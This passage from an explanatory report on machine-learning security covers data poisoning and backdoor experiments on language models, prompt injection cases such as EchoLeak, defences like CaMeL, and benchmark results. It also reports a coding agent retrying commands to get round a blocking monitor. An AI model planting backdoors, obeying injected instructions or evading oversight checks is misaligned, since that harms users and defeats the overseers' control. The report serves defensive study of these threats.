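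Attacks that could change each standardised feature by up to 0.5 succeeded less than 30% of the time against this small model, but more than half the time against adversarially trained networks with four or five hidden layers. The small model was also 99.94% accurate on unaltered traffic.

The comparison changes the number of features as well as the training method. The adversarially trained networks used all 123 features, so the attacker had about four times as many values to change, and small changes add up. The researchers would have had to apply adversarial training to the small model too to find out whether it is unnecessary, and they report no such test.

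elShehaby and Matrawy attribute ReLU's advantage to gradient masking, because ReLU's slope is zero for negative inputs. This is the obfuscated-gradient problem described earlier. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated seven of nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. elShehaby and Matrawy used only standard gradient attacks, which can't show whether the model is robust or gradient masking merely makes those attacks fail.

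They also consider gradient attacks impractical against real intrusion detectors, and call simple blind changes to traffic the most practical attack. Yet they didn't test the design against blind changes. Their results are a reason to avoid unnecessary layers and features, which slow training anyway, but don't show that the detector would withstand the attackers its owners are likely to face.

### Few known attacks and low risk

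The sceptics are right that reports of sophisticated attacks are rare, but this is weak evidence that the risk is low, because attacks may go unnoticed or unreported. When an attacker fools a spam filter, the filter records the message as harmless, just as it does genuine mail. If the recipient complains, the company may treat it as an ordinary error, and a company that does discover an attack has little reason to publicise it. The Incident Database search may also have missed relevant reports, because the people who file them may not use the researchers' terms.

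Simple evasion is still common, as in the summer 2026 phishing campaign described earlier. The senders' false file labels may not have fooled a machine learning model, but their success supports Berlin's point that criminals have little need for adversarial examples while simpler methods work.

But attackers' costs can change. Free tools already run the standard gradient attacks, including the one that elShehaby and Matrawy used. The remaining expense in Berlin's account is engineering work, and AI coding assistants have made much of that cheaper since 2022. Each simple trick that defenders block also makes the more elaborate ones relatively more attractive.

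Raff and colleagues recommend that companies estimate how common attacks are by having people carefully check a random sample of a model's decisions, including those that looked unremarkable. If the reviewers check n inputs and find no attacks, the company can be about 95% confident that attackers supply less than 3/n of all inputs. To show that the share is below one in 1,800, the break-even point in the example above, they would need to check about 5,400 inputs and find no attacks. The reviewers must be able to recognise an attack, which is easier for a fake login page than for a few altered bytes in a file, and they would have to repeat the check as attackers change their methods.

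## How a few poisoned documents can change a language model

Phishers try to get past an already trained model, whereas attackers who use data poisoning change the training data, so the developers themselves train the weakness into the model. Zhang and colleagues claim that low robustness can leave a system open to poisoning. Language models are a good test of this claim because much of their training data comes from strangers.

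A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. In pretraining, developers train it on an enormous collection of text, mostly from the public web, so anyone who publishes a web page may be writing pretraining data. In post-training, developers use much smaller sets of examples to teach it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.

### Poisoning with and without a trigger

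Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything. The attack on SpamBayes worked this way, and users would soon have noticed that ordinary mail was missing. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage in language models. They corrupted a share ε of the training text and compared each model's perplexity on clean text with that of an unpoisoned model. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a model finds a text. At a perplexity of 50, the model is as uncertain about each token, on average, as if it had to choose among 50 equally likely ones. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed

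Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Since a is positive, the same amount of corrupted text does less damage in a larger training set. If a were 1, for example, spreading the text through twenty times as much data would cut the damage to a twentieth.

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare word. An attacker who plants a backdoor only has to teach the model one extra rule and can leave its general behaviour unchanged.

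### The experiment with 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how many documents it takes to teach a model such a rule. Researchers from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into its training data at random. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half or twice as much text. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

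The poisoned documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. According to Anthropic, this behaviour is easy to measure during pretraining, while many others, such as writing insecure code, can be measured reliably only after further training.

The researchers gave each model 300 ordinary passages to continue, with and without the trigger at the end. They considered the attack successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The largest models were still vulnerable even though they had read over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

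Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments. They taught a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. The number of poisoned examples the model had seen predicted success, and the share made little difference. They also fine-tuned a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B, which means training it further on a small dataset. Here the backdoor made it answer harmful requests that it otherwise refused. A formula they fitted to these results is

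success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−(0.86^β))

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit as well, but the calculation gives an idea of what "near-constant" means.

### Why a fixed number is worse than a fixed percentage

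Earlier research assumed that the attacker controls a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1% in a 2024 study by Yiming Zhang and others. The poisoned documents in the 2025 experiment by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, which makes it possible to work out how many documents a given percentage represents.

| | Small model, 12 billion training tokens | Large model, 260 billion training tokens |
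|---|---|---|
| Documents needed if the attack takes 0.1% of the data | About 7,100 | About 155,000 |
| Documents needed if it takes 0.0035%, the share that worked on the small model | 250 | About 5,400 |
| Documents that worked in the experiment | 250 | 250, or 0.00016% of the data |

Because attackers need a fixed number of poisoned documents, collecting more training data gives no protection, and every extra website is another place to plant a document. More data would make poisoning harder if attackers had to poison a percentage of the training set instead.

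A plausible reason for the pattern is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so they give the model no evidence against the rule. Poisoning without a trigger has to overcome the influence of the clean data. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues used fine-tuning data to give models a hidden liking for a target such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism. The percentage of poisoned examples mattered in that study. In tests with Catholicism, 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, which is also 40%. This fits the explanation, though the two studies differ in many other ways.

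The fixed number also comes from models much smaller than today's largest. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern continues as models grow.

### Planting a harmful action

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more harmful backdoor than one that makes a model write gibberish after a strange word. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions, in this case writing commands for a computer to run. The backdoor was meant to make the agent write a command that would download and run the attacker's program. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the 100 billion pretraining tokens, and all the post-training data was clean.

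The more effective trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name. The largest agent had 32 attempts at each request that contained such a path. It wrote the malicious command at least once for 92.7% of the requests, and in about half of all attempts. When the trigger was a rare string, the figures were 10.5% and 1.8%.

At 0.1% of the data, the experiment used about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as the 250 in the 2025 experiment, though they were shorter. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest agent wrote the command at least once for only 1.4% of requests. In five runs with 250 documents, the agents never wrote it. The tests with fewer documents were single runs, and results varied a lot between runs even at 0.1%, so these tests can't establish the minimum amount of poison needed. But they suggest that making a model take a dangerous action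 requires much more poison than making it write gibberish.

That may change with model size. For the file-path trigger, the share of requests that produced the command rose from 13.1% in the smallest agent to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but they base this on three small models. The comparison also doesn't test whether the number of documents needed stays constant as training sets grow, because all three models received the same amount of data.

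### Whether backdoors survive post-training

Souly and colleagues found that their German backdoor was easy to remove. In GPT-3.5, where they had planted it by fine-tuning, training on about 100 German questions with English answers cut its success rate below 30%. Similar training brought it close to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. However, these examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't choose examples that oppose it.

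The post-training in the agent experiment was more realistic. It taught the models to follow instructions, avoid harmful answers and write working commands, and was unrelated to the backdoor. For the file-path trigger in the largest agent, the success rate was 92.0% after the first stage of post-training and 92.7% after the last.

Poisoning without a trigger seems to fade more during post-training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models on text that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of the data, their largest model's preference for the favoured company rose by 19.0 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after the model was trained to follow instructions. Their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect. Larger models thus lost more of this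 kind of poisoning, although larger agents were more likely to keep the backdoor. Developers can't assume that post-training will remove poisoning, or that size alone determines whether it does.

### Getting documents into the training set

Souly and colleagues put their poisoned documents directly into the training data, but a real attacker has to publish them and hope that a developer collects them. Anthropic considers this a greater obstacle than the number of documents, and points out that anyone who could guarantee that one web page would be included could make that page longer.

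Graf and colleagues estimated the chance of success for comments posted on other people's websites. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying these gives

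0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training set. But most of those attempts would fail only because the page had no comments. An attacker who skipped such pages would need about 6,300.

The true number could be much higher. For ethical reasons, the researchers replaced comments in saved copies of pages instead of posting any, so the estimate doesn't account for moderators or spam filters. It also relies on one set of public data filters, and companies may use stricter ones. The planted comments averaged under 40 words, far shorter than the poisoned documents in the 2025 experiment, so 250 of them might not be enough to plant a backdoor.

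Whichever route attackers use, they act before the model exists. They don't need its parameters or its answers to queries, so keeping the finished model secret, as Gmail now does with its file-type model, doesn't stop them. But they can't test the attack on the finished model in advance, and they don't know which developers will collect their documents.

After poisoning the training data, an attacker also needs the trigger to reach the model while people are using it. If the trigger is a rare string, the attacker has to place it in something the model will read. A file path containing a company's name may already be on the victim's computer, so the victim can set off the backdoor with an ordinary request.

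### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

Developers test a model on questions that don't contain the trigger, and a poisoned model performs normally on those questions. In the agent experiment, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model. When Souly and colleagues added the German backdoor to a model, none of its scores on eight standard tests changed by more than one percentage point.

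The measure r from the first section, the correctness lost to a disturbance, has the same weakness. Suppose the trigger appears in one of every million inputs and the model fails on all of those inputs. Its accuracy falls by at most 0.0001 percentage points, so r is practically zero. The model therefore counts as robust to the disturbance to its training data, yet anyone who knows the trigger can make it fail. Average robustness is a poor guide to whether an attacker can plant a backdoor.

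Testers would find the problem at once if they knew the trigger, but they have almost no chance of guessing it. A model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens has 8 × 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers.

### Defences and what they assume

Developers can try to keep poison out by choosing their sources. This assumes that they know where each document came from and that the trusted sites control what appears on their pages. A page from a respected newspaper may still carry comments from strangers, so Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or filtering them separately. Using only trusted sites would also leave developers with much less training data, since Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, the collection whose filters the researchers tested.

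Filtering depends on poisoned documents looking different from clean ones, as gibberish probably does. Some developers rewrite web text with a language model to improve their data. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims. Hu and colleagues planted their backdoor more successfully with ordinary prose than with sample conversations, and ordinary prose is harder to filter.

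*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of several filters on 100 poisoned and 5,040 harmless examples. Most configurations caught none of the poisoned ones. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences on their data, and none reliably stopped the attack, even when the filter had a full description of it. However, their main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, a far higher share than an outsider could expect to place in web data.

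An imperfect filter still makes the attacker work harder. If an attack needs 250 poisoned documents to get through, a filter that catches 90% of such documents raises the number the attacker must plant to about 2,500. But the attacker may be able to test documents against public filters first, which would lower the catch rate.

Another defence limits how much any one record can influence the model, for example by capping its effect on each training step and adding random noise. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a survey of language model security, lists noise among the defences against poisoning. Limiting influence doesn't require anyone to recognise the poison, but it assumes that the attacker controls few records, so it is much less reassuring against 250 documents that teach the same rule. The noise can also make the model less accurate, and may keep it from learning rare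 facts as well as rare triggers. A later section explains differential privacy, which turns such a limit into a mathematical guarantee.

Developers can also look for backdoors after training. According to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), the methods for doing this assume access to the model's parameters and a small set of clean data. A company usually has both for its own model, but its customers may not have the parameters.

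Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the model. This is an advantage when the defender knows what to look for. But removing a bad document from the dataset doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it, and retraining a large model from scratch is very expensive.

Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, and to require a person's approval for risky ones. This defence works whatever the trigger is, provided the check flags the command as dangerous. It wouldn't help someone who asks a poisoned chatbot which vaccine to choose and believes the answer.

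## Prompt injection in language-model agents and defences outside the model

An attacker can often control some of what an agent reads, even without access to its training data. In prompt injection, someone puts instructions in an email, web page or other material, and a language model that reads them follows them against its user's wishes. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), technical director David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides an instruction in a CV to approve it, and the model does.

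### From a mistake to an action

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers connect it to tools, such as a mailbox search or a payment service, and write a program that runs a tool whenever the model outputs a correctly formatted request for it. The program adds the tool's result to the text so far, and the model predicts what comes next. The cycle repeats until the task is finished.

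The model works from one long text that includes the developer's instructions, the user's request and everything the tools have returned. If it treats a sentence in a stranger's email as a request, it may output a tool call, which the program will run with the user's permissions. An attack on a recruiter's model that only scores CVs can only get a weak candidate a good score. If the model could also send email, a CV might make it forward the other candidates' applications. David C advises developers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

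A flaw called EchoLeak showed that prompt injection could expose confidential data in a widely used product. The product was Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's emails and files to answer questions. According to Reddy and Gujral (2025), the flaw arose because Copilot put text from outsiders' emails into the same prompt as internal documents. Copilot could then take an outsider's words as instructions, and the safeguards around the model failed to stop the attack. Someone outside a company could have obtained its data by sending one email to an employee. The employee didn't have to click on anything, only to use Copilot as usual.

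Researchers at Aim Security reported the flaw, known as EchoLeak, to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public in June. The Spanish cybersecurity agency INCIBE's record of the flaw, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

Anyone can subscribe to an assistant like Copilot and practise attacks on it before sending an email to a victim. The phishers discussed in an earlier section lacked this advantage because they could rarely see a detector's verdict.

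### Robustness and the missing boundary

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers prompt injection in its chapter on robustness and describes a form of adversarial training as the remedy. An automated attacker called GPT-Red writes injections, and the model learns to resist them while still completing its legitimate tasks. This approach treats prompt injection as evasion with a much larger space of inputs. An attacker who writes a web page can use any words, in any language, at any length, while one who alters a small photograph may only be allowed to change each pixel value by a few brightness levels. A perturbation budget has no obvious meaning for prompt injection, just as it had none for the posters that cars mistook for road signs.

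David C thinks the problem is deeper, and explains why by comparing it with SQL injection, an older attack on websites. Databases take commands in a language called SQL. A carelessly built website inserts a visitor's text directly into a command, so a visitor can type something that the database will execute. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which pass the text to the database separately from the command, so the database never treats the text as a command.

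Unlike a database running parameterised queries, a language model does not separate instructions from data. It predicts the next token in the same way whether the text came from its user or from a stranger. Developers can mark the stranger's text and train the model to ignore instructions inside the marks, but training does not guarantee that it will. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

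The two views are compatible. Prompt injection fits the definition of adversarial robustness, and the missing boundary explains why training can't guarantee success. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that OpenAI has said the problem may never be fully solved. Even without a guarantee, models could learn to tell instructions from data very reliably, and only testing can show whether they have.

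Detecting prompt injection is harder than recognising a road sign under stickers, because even a human reader can't always decide from the input alone. The words "please send the latest contract" may come from the user, from a colleague whose email the user wants answered, or from a thief. Whether an agent should obey them depends on who wrote them and what the user has authorised.

### How often current models fail

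Much of the public evidence comes from Gray Swan, a company that runs contests in which people attack AI systems. It turns the attacks into a benchmark, which covers agents that write code, use other software tools or operate a computer through its screen. An attack succeeds if text the agent reads makes it do something harmful, such as leaking data or making an unauthorised payment.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports results on 1,810 attacks, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives figures from Gray Swan's public tracker.

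| Figures from | Model | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Schneier on Security | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Schneier on Security | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Schneier on Security | Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| Schneier on Security | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| UA.News | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 2.3% |
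| UA.News | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | 94.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score differs between the companies' figures, so the attacks or settings must have differed, and only figures from the same source are safe to compare. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's, and Astra's was about a third. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the card.

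The best models resist prompt injection far better than the worst. A determined attacker would probably succeed against an agent built on Nemotron with no other protection. UA.News reports that models with public parameters generally did worse than private ones.

Astra's results look even better on OpenAI's internal test. The success rate of indirect attacks, which hide instructions in third-party material, fell from 3.77% per attempt for Sol to 0.21% for Astra. But the attacks in that test come from GPT-Red, which OpenAI also trained Astra to resist. An image classifier likewise does best against the attack it trained on. The improvement was eighteenfold on OpenAI's attacks but only about threefold on Gray Swan's, although the two tests count attempts differently.

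Results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026 an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Such computer use still caused most of the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5's remaining failures on Gray Swan's benchmark, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026).

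Added safeguards can matter more than the model. VentureBeat reports that in tests of Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without Anthropic's safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder reports no successes against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the 3/n rule from the phishing section, that result is still compatible with a true success rate of about 2.3% on similar scenarios, although The Decoder's headline suggests that the problem may be solved.

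Most of these tests use existing attacks or attackers that the developer built, but an attacker can also invent new attacks. In 2025, one group of researchers used adaptive attacks to defeat most of the published language-model defences they tested. Such attacks had already defeated many defences for image classifiers.

### Repeated attempts

As with the altered Gmail attachments, an attacker can easily try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A 1% rate is realistic. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports this rate from a test against an adaptive attacker and describes it as a meaningful risk.

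Real attempts are not independent. In Gray Swan's results for an earlier model, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, repetition helped less than the same calculation predicts.

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

A likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose half of all scenarios are immune and each attempt on the rest succeeds 2% of the time. The average success rate for one attempt is then 1%, but at least one of 100 attempts succeeds in only about 43% of scenarios, because attempts on the immune half always fail. This average understates the risk to an agent in the other half, where the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 87%.

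An attacker with no particular victim in mind can succeed by targeting many people once each. Suppose 10,000 people have agents that read the same malicious email, and each agent has a 0.2% chance of obeying it, which was Opus 5's rate for a single attempt on Gray Swan's benchmark. The attacker can expect about 20 successes. This estimate holds even if the agents' failures are correlated, but it assumes that the email works as well as Gray Swan's selected attacks and that every agent has permissions worth exploiting. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that a success rate in such tests is not the probability of a real breach.

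### Securing the system around a fragile model

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) argued for protecting the system as well as the model, two years before anyone used the term "prompt injection". The team, from Microsoft and the University of Washington, had examined deployed machine learning systems with millions of users. Their experience supported Gilmer and colleagues' view that real attackers seldom need small perturbations, and they found simpler attacks just as hard to stop.

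Their approach comes from systems security, where engineers have long had to build secure systems with some insecure parts. Engineers start with a threat model, then try to increase the attacker's work factor, the effort an attack takes. The defence succeeds when an attack takes more effort than it is worth, even if the attack is still possible. Raff and colleagues later made a similar case for cheaper controls (see the phishing section).

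Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded on their first attempt, even when they knew every detail of the system. They therefore suggest that a system stop answering someone who has sent several suspicious inputs. In the example above, with a 1% chance of success per attempt, locking an attacker out after 10 attempts cuts their overall chance of success from 63% to 9.6%, although the model itself is no more robust.

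A lockout is less effective for agents, because an attacker can send each attempt from a new address or to a new victim. The provider may still see a pattern of attempts across victims that no single victim could see. David C recommends logging what agents read and which tools they request, since an attacker refining an attack will probably cause some failed tool requests before succeeding.

Evtimov and colleagues also found that many weaknesses came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. One model might accept an invalid input and pass the result to a second model that was not designed to handle it. Making each model more accurate did not fix these errors. They write from experience, without naming the systems or giving figures, so their paper is more useful as an argument than as a measurement. But agents have since had the same problem, as CaMeL's later history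 shows.

### How CaMeL separates plans from data

CaMeL, a design published in 2025 by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, builds on an idea from the programmer Simon Willison. He proposed giving an agent one language model that can use tools but never reads untrusted text, and another that reads untrusted text but has no tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL turns this idea into a working system.

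1. The planning model sees the request and a description of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program in the language Python that finds the notes, has them summarised, looks up Dana's address and emails her the summary.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and stores the notes under a name that the program can refer to. The planning model never sees their contents.
3. The reading model, which has no tools, receives the notes and writes the summary.
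4. The software keeps track of where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Because the summary came from the notes, any restriction on the notes applies to it too.
5. Before sending the email, the software checks it against the owner's rules. One rule might forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't authorised to read it.

Suppose the notes contain a hidden instruction to email them to a competitor. The instruction may cause the reading model to write a strange summary, but the model can't send anything. The program has no line that emails a competitor, and nothing in the notes can add one.

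CaMeL guarantees that the agent takes only actions allowed by a plan made from trusted information. Untrusted text can influence which branch of the plan the software follows, but can't add one. The guarantee holds even if neither model recognises an injection, so it covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, but it depends on the software that runs the plan. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that even a restricted version of Python has features that make a program's behaviour hard to verify in advance, and recommends a simpler language built for security.

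CaMeL's guarantee covers the agent's actions but not the truth of what it reports, so an attacker who controls the notes can still make Dana's summary false. If the plan takes the recipient's address from the notes instead of the user's contacts, the attacker can also choose the address, and only a rule can stop the email. Someone has to write these rules for each tool, and a missing rule leaves a gap. CaMeL also trusts the user's request completely, so a user who copies a stranger's text into it lets the stranger influence the plan.

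Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL was much more secure than several simpler defences on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents under attack. The simpler defences included marking untrusted text and repeating the user's request after it. The researchers call CaMeL's loss in completed tasks comparatively modest.

### Agents that give each other orders

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether the guarantee holds when one CaMeL agent gives work to another. They built a three-agent system in which a coordinator had one agent fetch information about job applicants from a database and another send a summary to a colleague. When the researchers planted an instruction in the database, the system also emailed the summary to an outside address.

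Each agent had followed CaMeL's design. The coordinator treated the database's contents as untrusted, but it included the summary in its message to the sending agent, which treated the whole message, including the untrusted text, as a trusted request from its user. The colleague still received the summary, so a test that checked only whether the agents had completed their task would not have detected the problem.

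The researchers also prove that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy of agents has this gap if one of its tools returns untrusted data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for trusted instructions and another for untrusted data. The receiving agent's planning model sees only the instructions, and the data keeps the labels that record where it came from.

In tests with five language models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. These averages probably understate the importance of the drop from 0.2% to 0.0%, because an attacker who knows about the gap left by using CaMeL separately will aim for it. The researchers switched off CaMeL's rules about data for these experiments, so the results cover attacks that change the agents' plans, but not attacks that leak data through a plan that is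 working as intended.

Other developers also restrict what an agent can do. Microsoft's FIDES, which PYMNTS describes, tracks the flow of information and enforces fixed rules, as CaMeL does. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Anthropic took a different approach with Opus 5.5, adding a classifier that examines a coding agent's actions before they run, and a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what programs can reach.

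A classifier requires no advance plan, so it interferes less with the agent's work, but it is another model that an attacker may be able to fool. A sandbox enforces firm but usually broad limits. If it allows email, an attacker may still be able to use an injected instruction to send data out that way. CaMeL can permit one email and block another because it tracks where the contents came from.

The agent may also try to get around a check. OpenAI's coding agents can run with a second model that blocks risky commands. In tests that began just after the second model had blocked a command, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs at its highest effort setting, mostly by trying similar commands again, while Astra never did. An outside check is more dependable when the agent has no way to bypass it.

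### What the limits cost

Restrictions make agents less useful, and some tasks conflict with CaMeL's basic idea. If a programmer asks an agent to fix whatever fault a customer has reported, the planning model can't list the steps in advance, because they depend on a report it isn't allowed to read. Similarly, someone who asks an agent to deal with the day's email wants strangers' messages to affect what it does.

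A plan with branches can handle some of these tasks. For example, if the airline's email reports a cancelled flight, the plan might have the agent search for another one and show the user the options. An attacker who fakes the email can then trigger a pointless search but not a payment. Separating instructions from data cannot prevent attacks that rely on false information, and a human assistant might believe the same fake email.

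Peters-Gill and colleagues found that multi-CaMeL tended to reduce task completion less as models became more capable, and reduced it only modestly for the strongest models. This is encouraging for tasks that a model can plan in advance but sometimes plans badly. It is less relevant to the customer's fault report, because even a very capable model can't base a plan on the contents of a message it hasn't read.

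Developers could let the agent read freely but have it ask the user to approve anything risky. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when to ask. In tests with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, the policy reduced the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Astra's rate of leaking data was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. These tests studied an agent's own mistakes more than attacks, but they show a weakness of the method. The policy is text that the model has to follow, so a model that misjudges a situation may never ask. Software that always requires approval before a payment doesn't have this weakness, but users who get constant requests may stop reading them.

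David C prefers a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule EchoLeak would have been harmless, because Copilot would have lost access to the company's files while it was reading an outsider's email. But Copilot also couldn't have compared a supplier's email with the company's contract, which is the sort of work people buy such an assistant to do.

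How much usefulness to give up for security depends on the harm an agent could do. A coding agent that works on a copy of a program, with no passwords or internet access, can act on a stranger's bug report, because the worst result is bad code that a programmer can reject. An agent that can transfer money shouldn't let a stranger's text influence its plans, even if the model resists 99.8% of attacks. For systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests a language model may be the wrong tool.

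## How testing frameworks and the EU AI Act separate robustness, security and privacy

The previous section described a job candidate who hid an instruction in a CV, which the recruiter's model then followed. Whether this is a failure of robustness or of security depends on which classification the tester uses. OpenAI covers prompt injection in the robustness chapter of its GPT-6 Astra system card. The EU's AI Act, which regulates software that screens job applicants, covers such attacks under cybersecurity. The classification can determine which team runs the test and which legal standard the result has to meet.

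### Eight properties to test

Zhang and colleagues list eight properties a test might examine: correctness, model relevance, robustness, security, data privacy, efficiency, fairness and interpretability. Efficiency is how fast a system trains and makes predictions, and interpretability is how well a person can understand the cause of a decision. Model relevance compares the learning algorithm's complexity with the minimum the data require. An algorithm that is too complex tends to overfit, learning quirks of its training examples and doing badly on new ones.

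They accept that these properties can share causes, but argue that testers should treat them separately because each affects the system's behaviour differently. Overfitting, for example, may cause a spam filter both to mislabel new emails and to change its answer when someone misspells a word. A simpler filter might do better on both, but a tester who measured only its accuracy on new emails wouldn't find out whether misspellings still changed its answers.

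Separating these properties is also practical because their tests need different materials. Measuring correctness requires the right answer for each input, which often means paying people to label data. Local robustness, defined in the first section, requires only that the model give the same answer before and after a small change to the input, so testers can check it on unlabelled inputs. A privacy test usually needs some records from the training data and similar records that weren't used for training. A security test needs a threat model and, ideally, access to the whole system.

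Zhang and colleagues nevertheless review robustness and security together. Their search may have made the two subjects look more closely related than they are. They searched for the name of every property on their list except security, so they probably found security research more easily if it also mentioned robustness. Of the 144 papers they collected, 93 focused on correctness and robustness, and only a few tested privacy.

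They say that privacy research at the time was mainly about preserving privacy rather than detecting violations. Their definition of privacy may help explain this. Differential privacy is a property of the training program, so a tester can't establish it by feeding inputs to one finished model. Robustness to small changes is a property of the finished model, so anyone who can run the model can look for a counterexample.

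### Two classifications from NIST

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023), which is voluntary guidance, describes trustworthy AI by seven characteristics:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

In NIST's framework, robustness comes under "valid and reliable" and means that a system maintains its performance in a variety of circumstances. Adversarial examples, data poisoning and the theft of models or training data come under "secure and resilient", so what researchers call adversarial robustness falls mostly under security. A leaked medical record would concern both security and privacy. NIST is revising the framework, so these headings may change.

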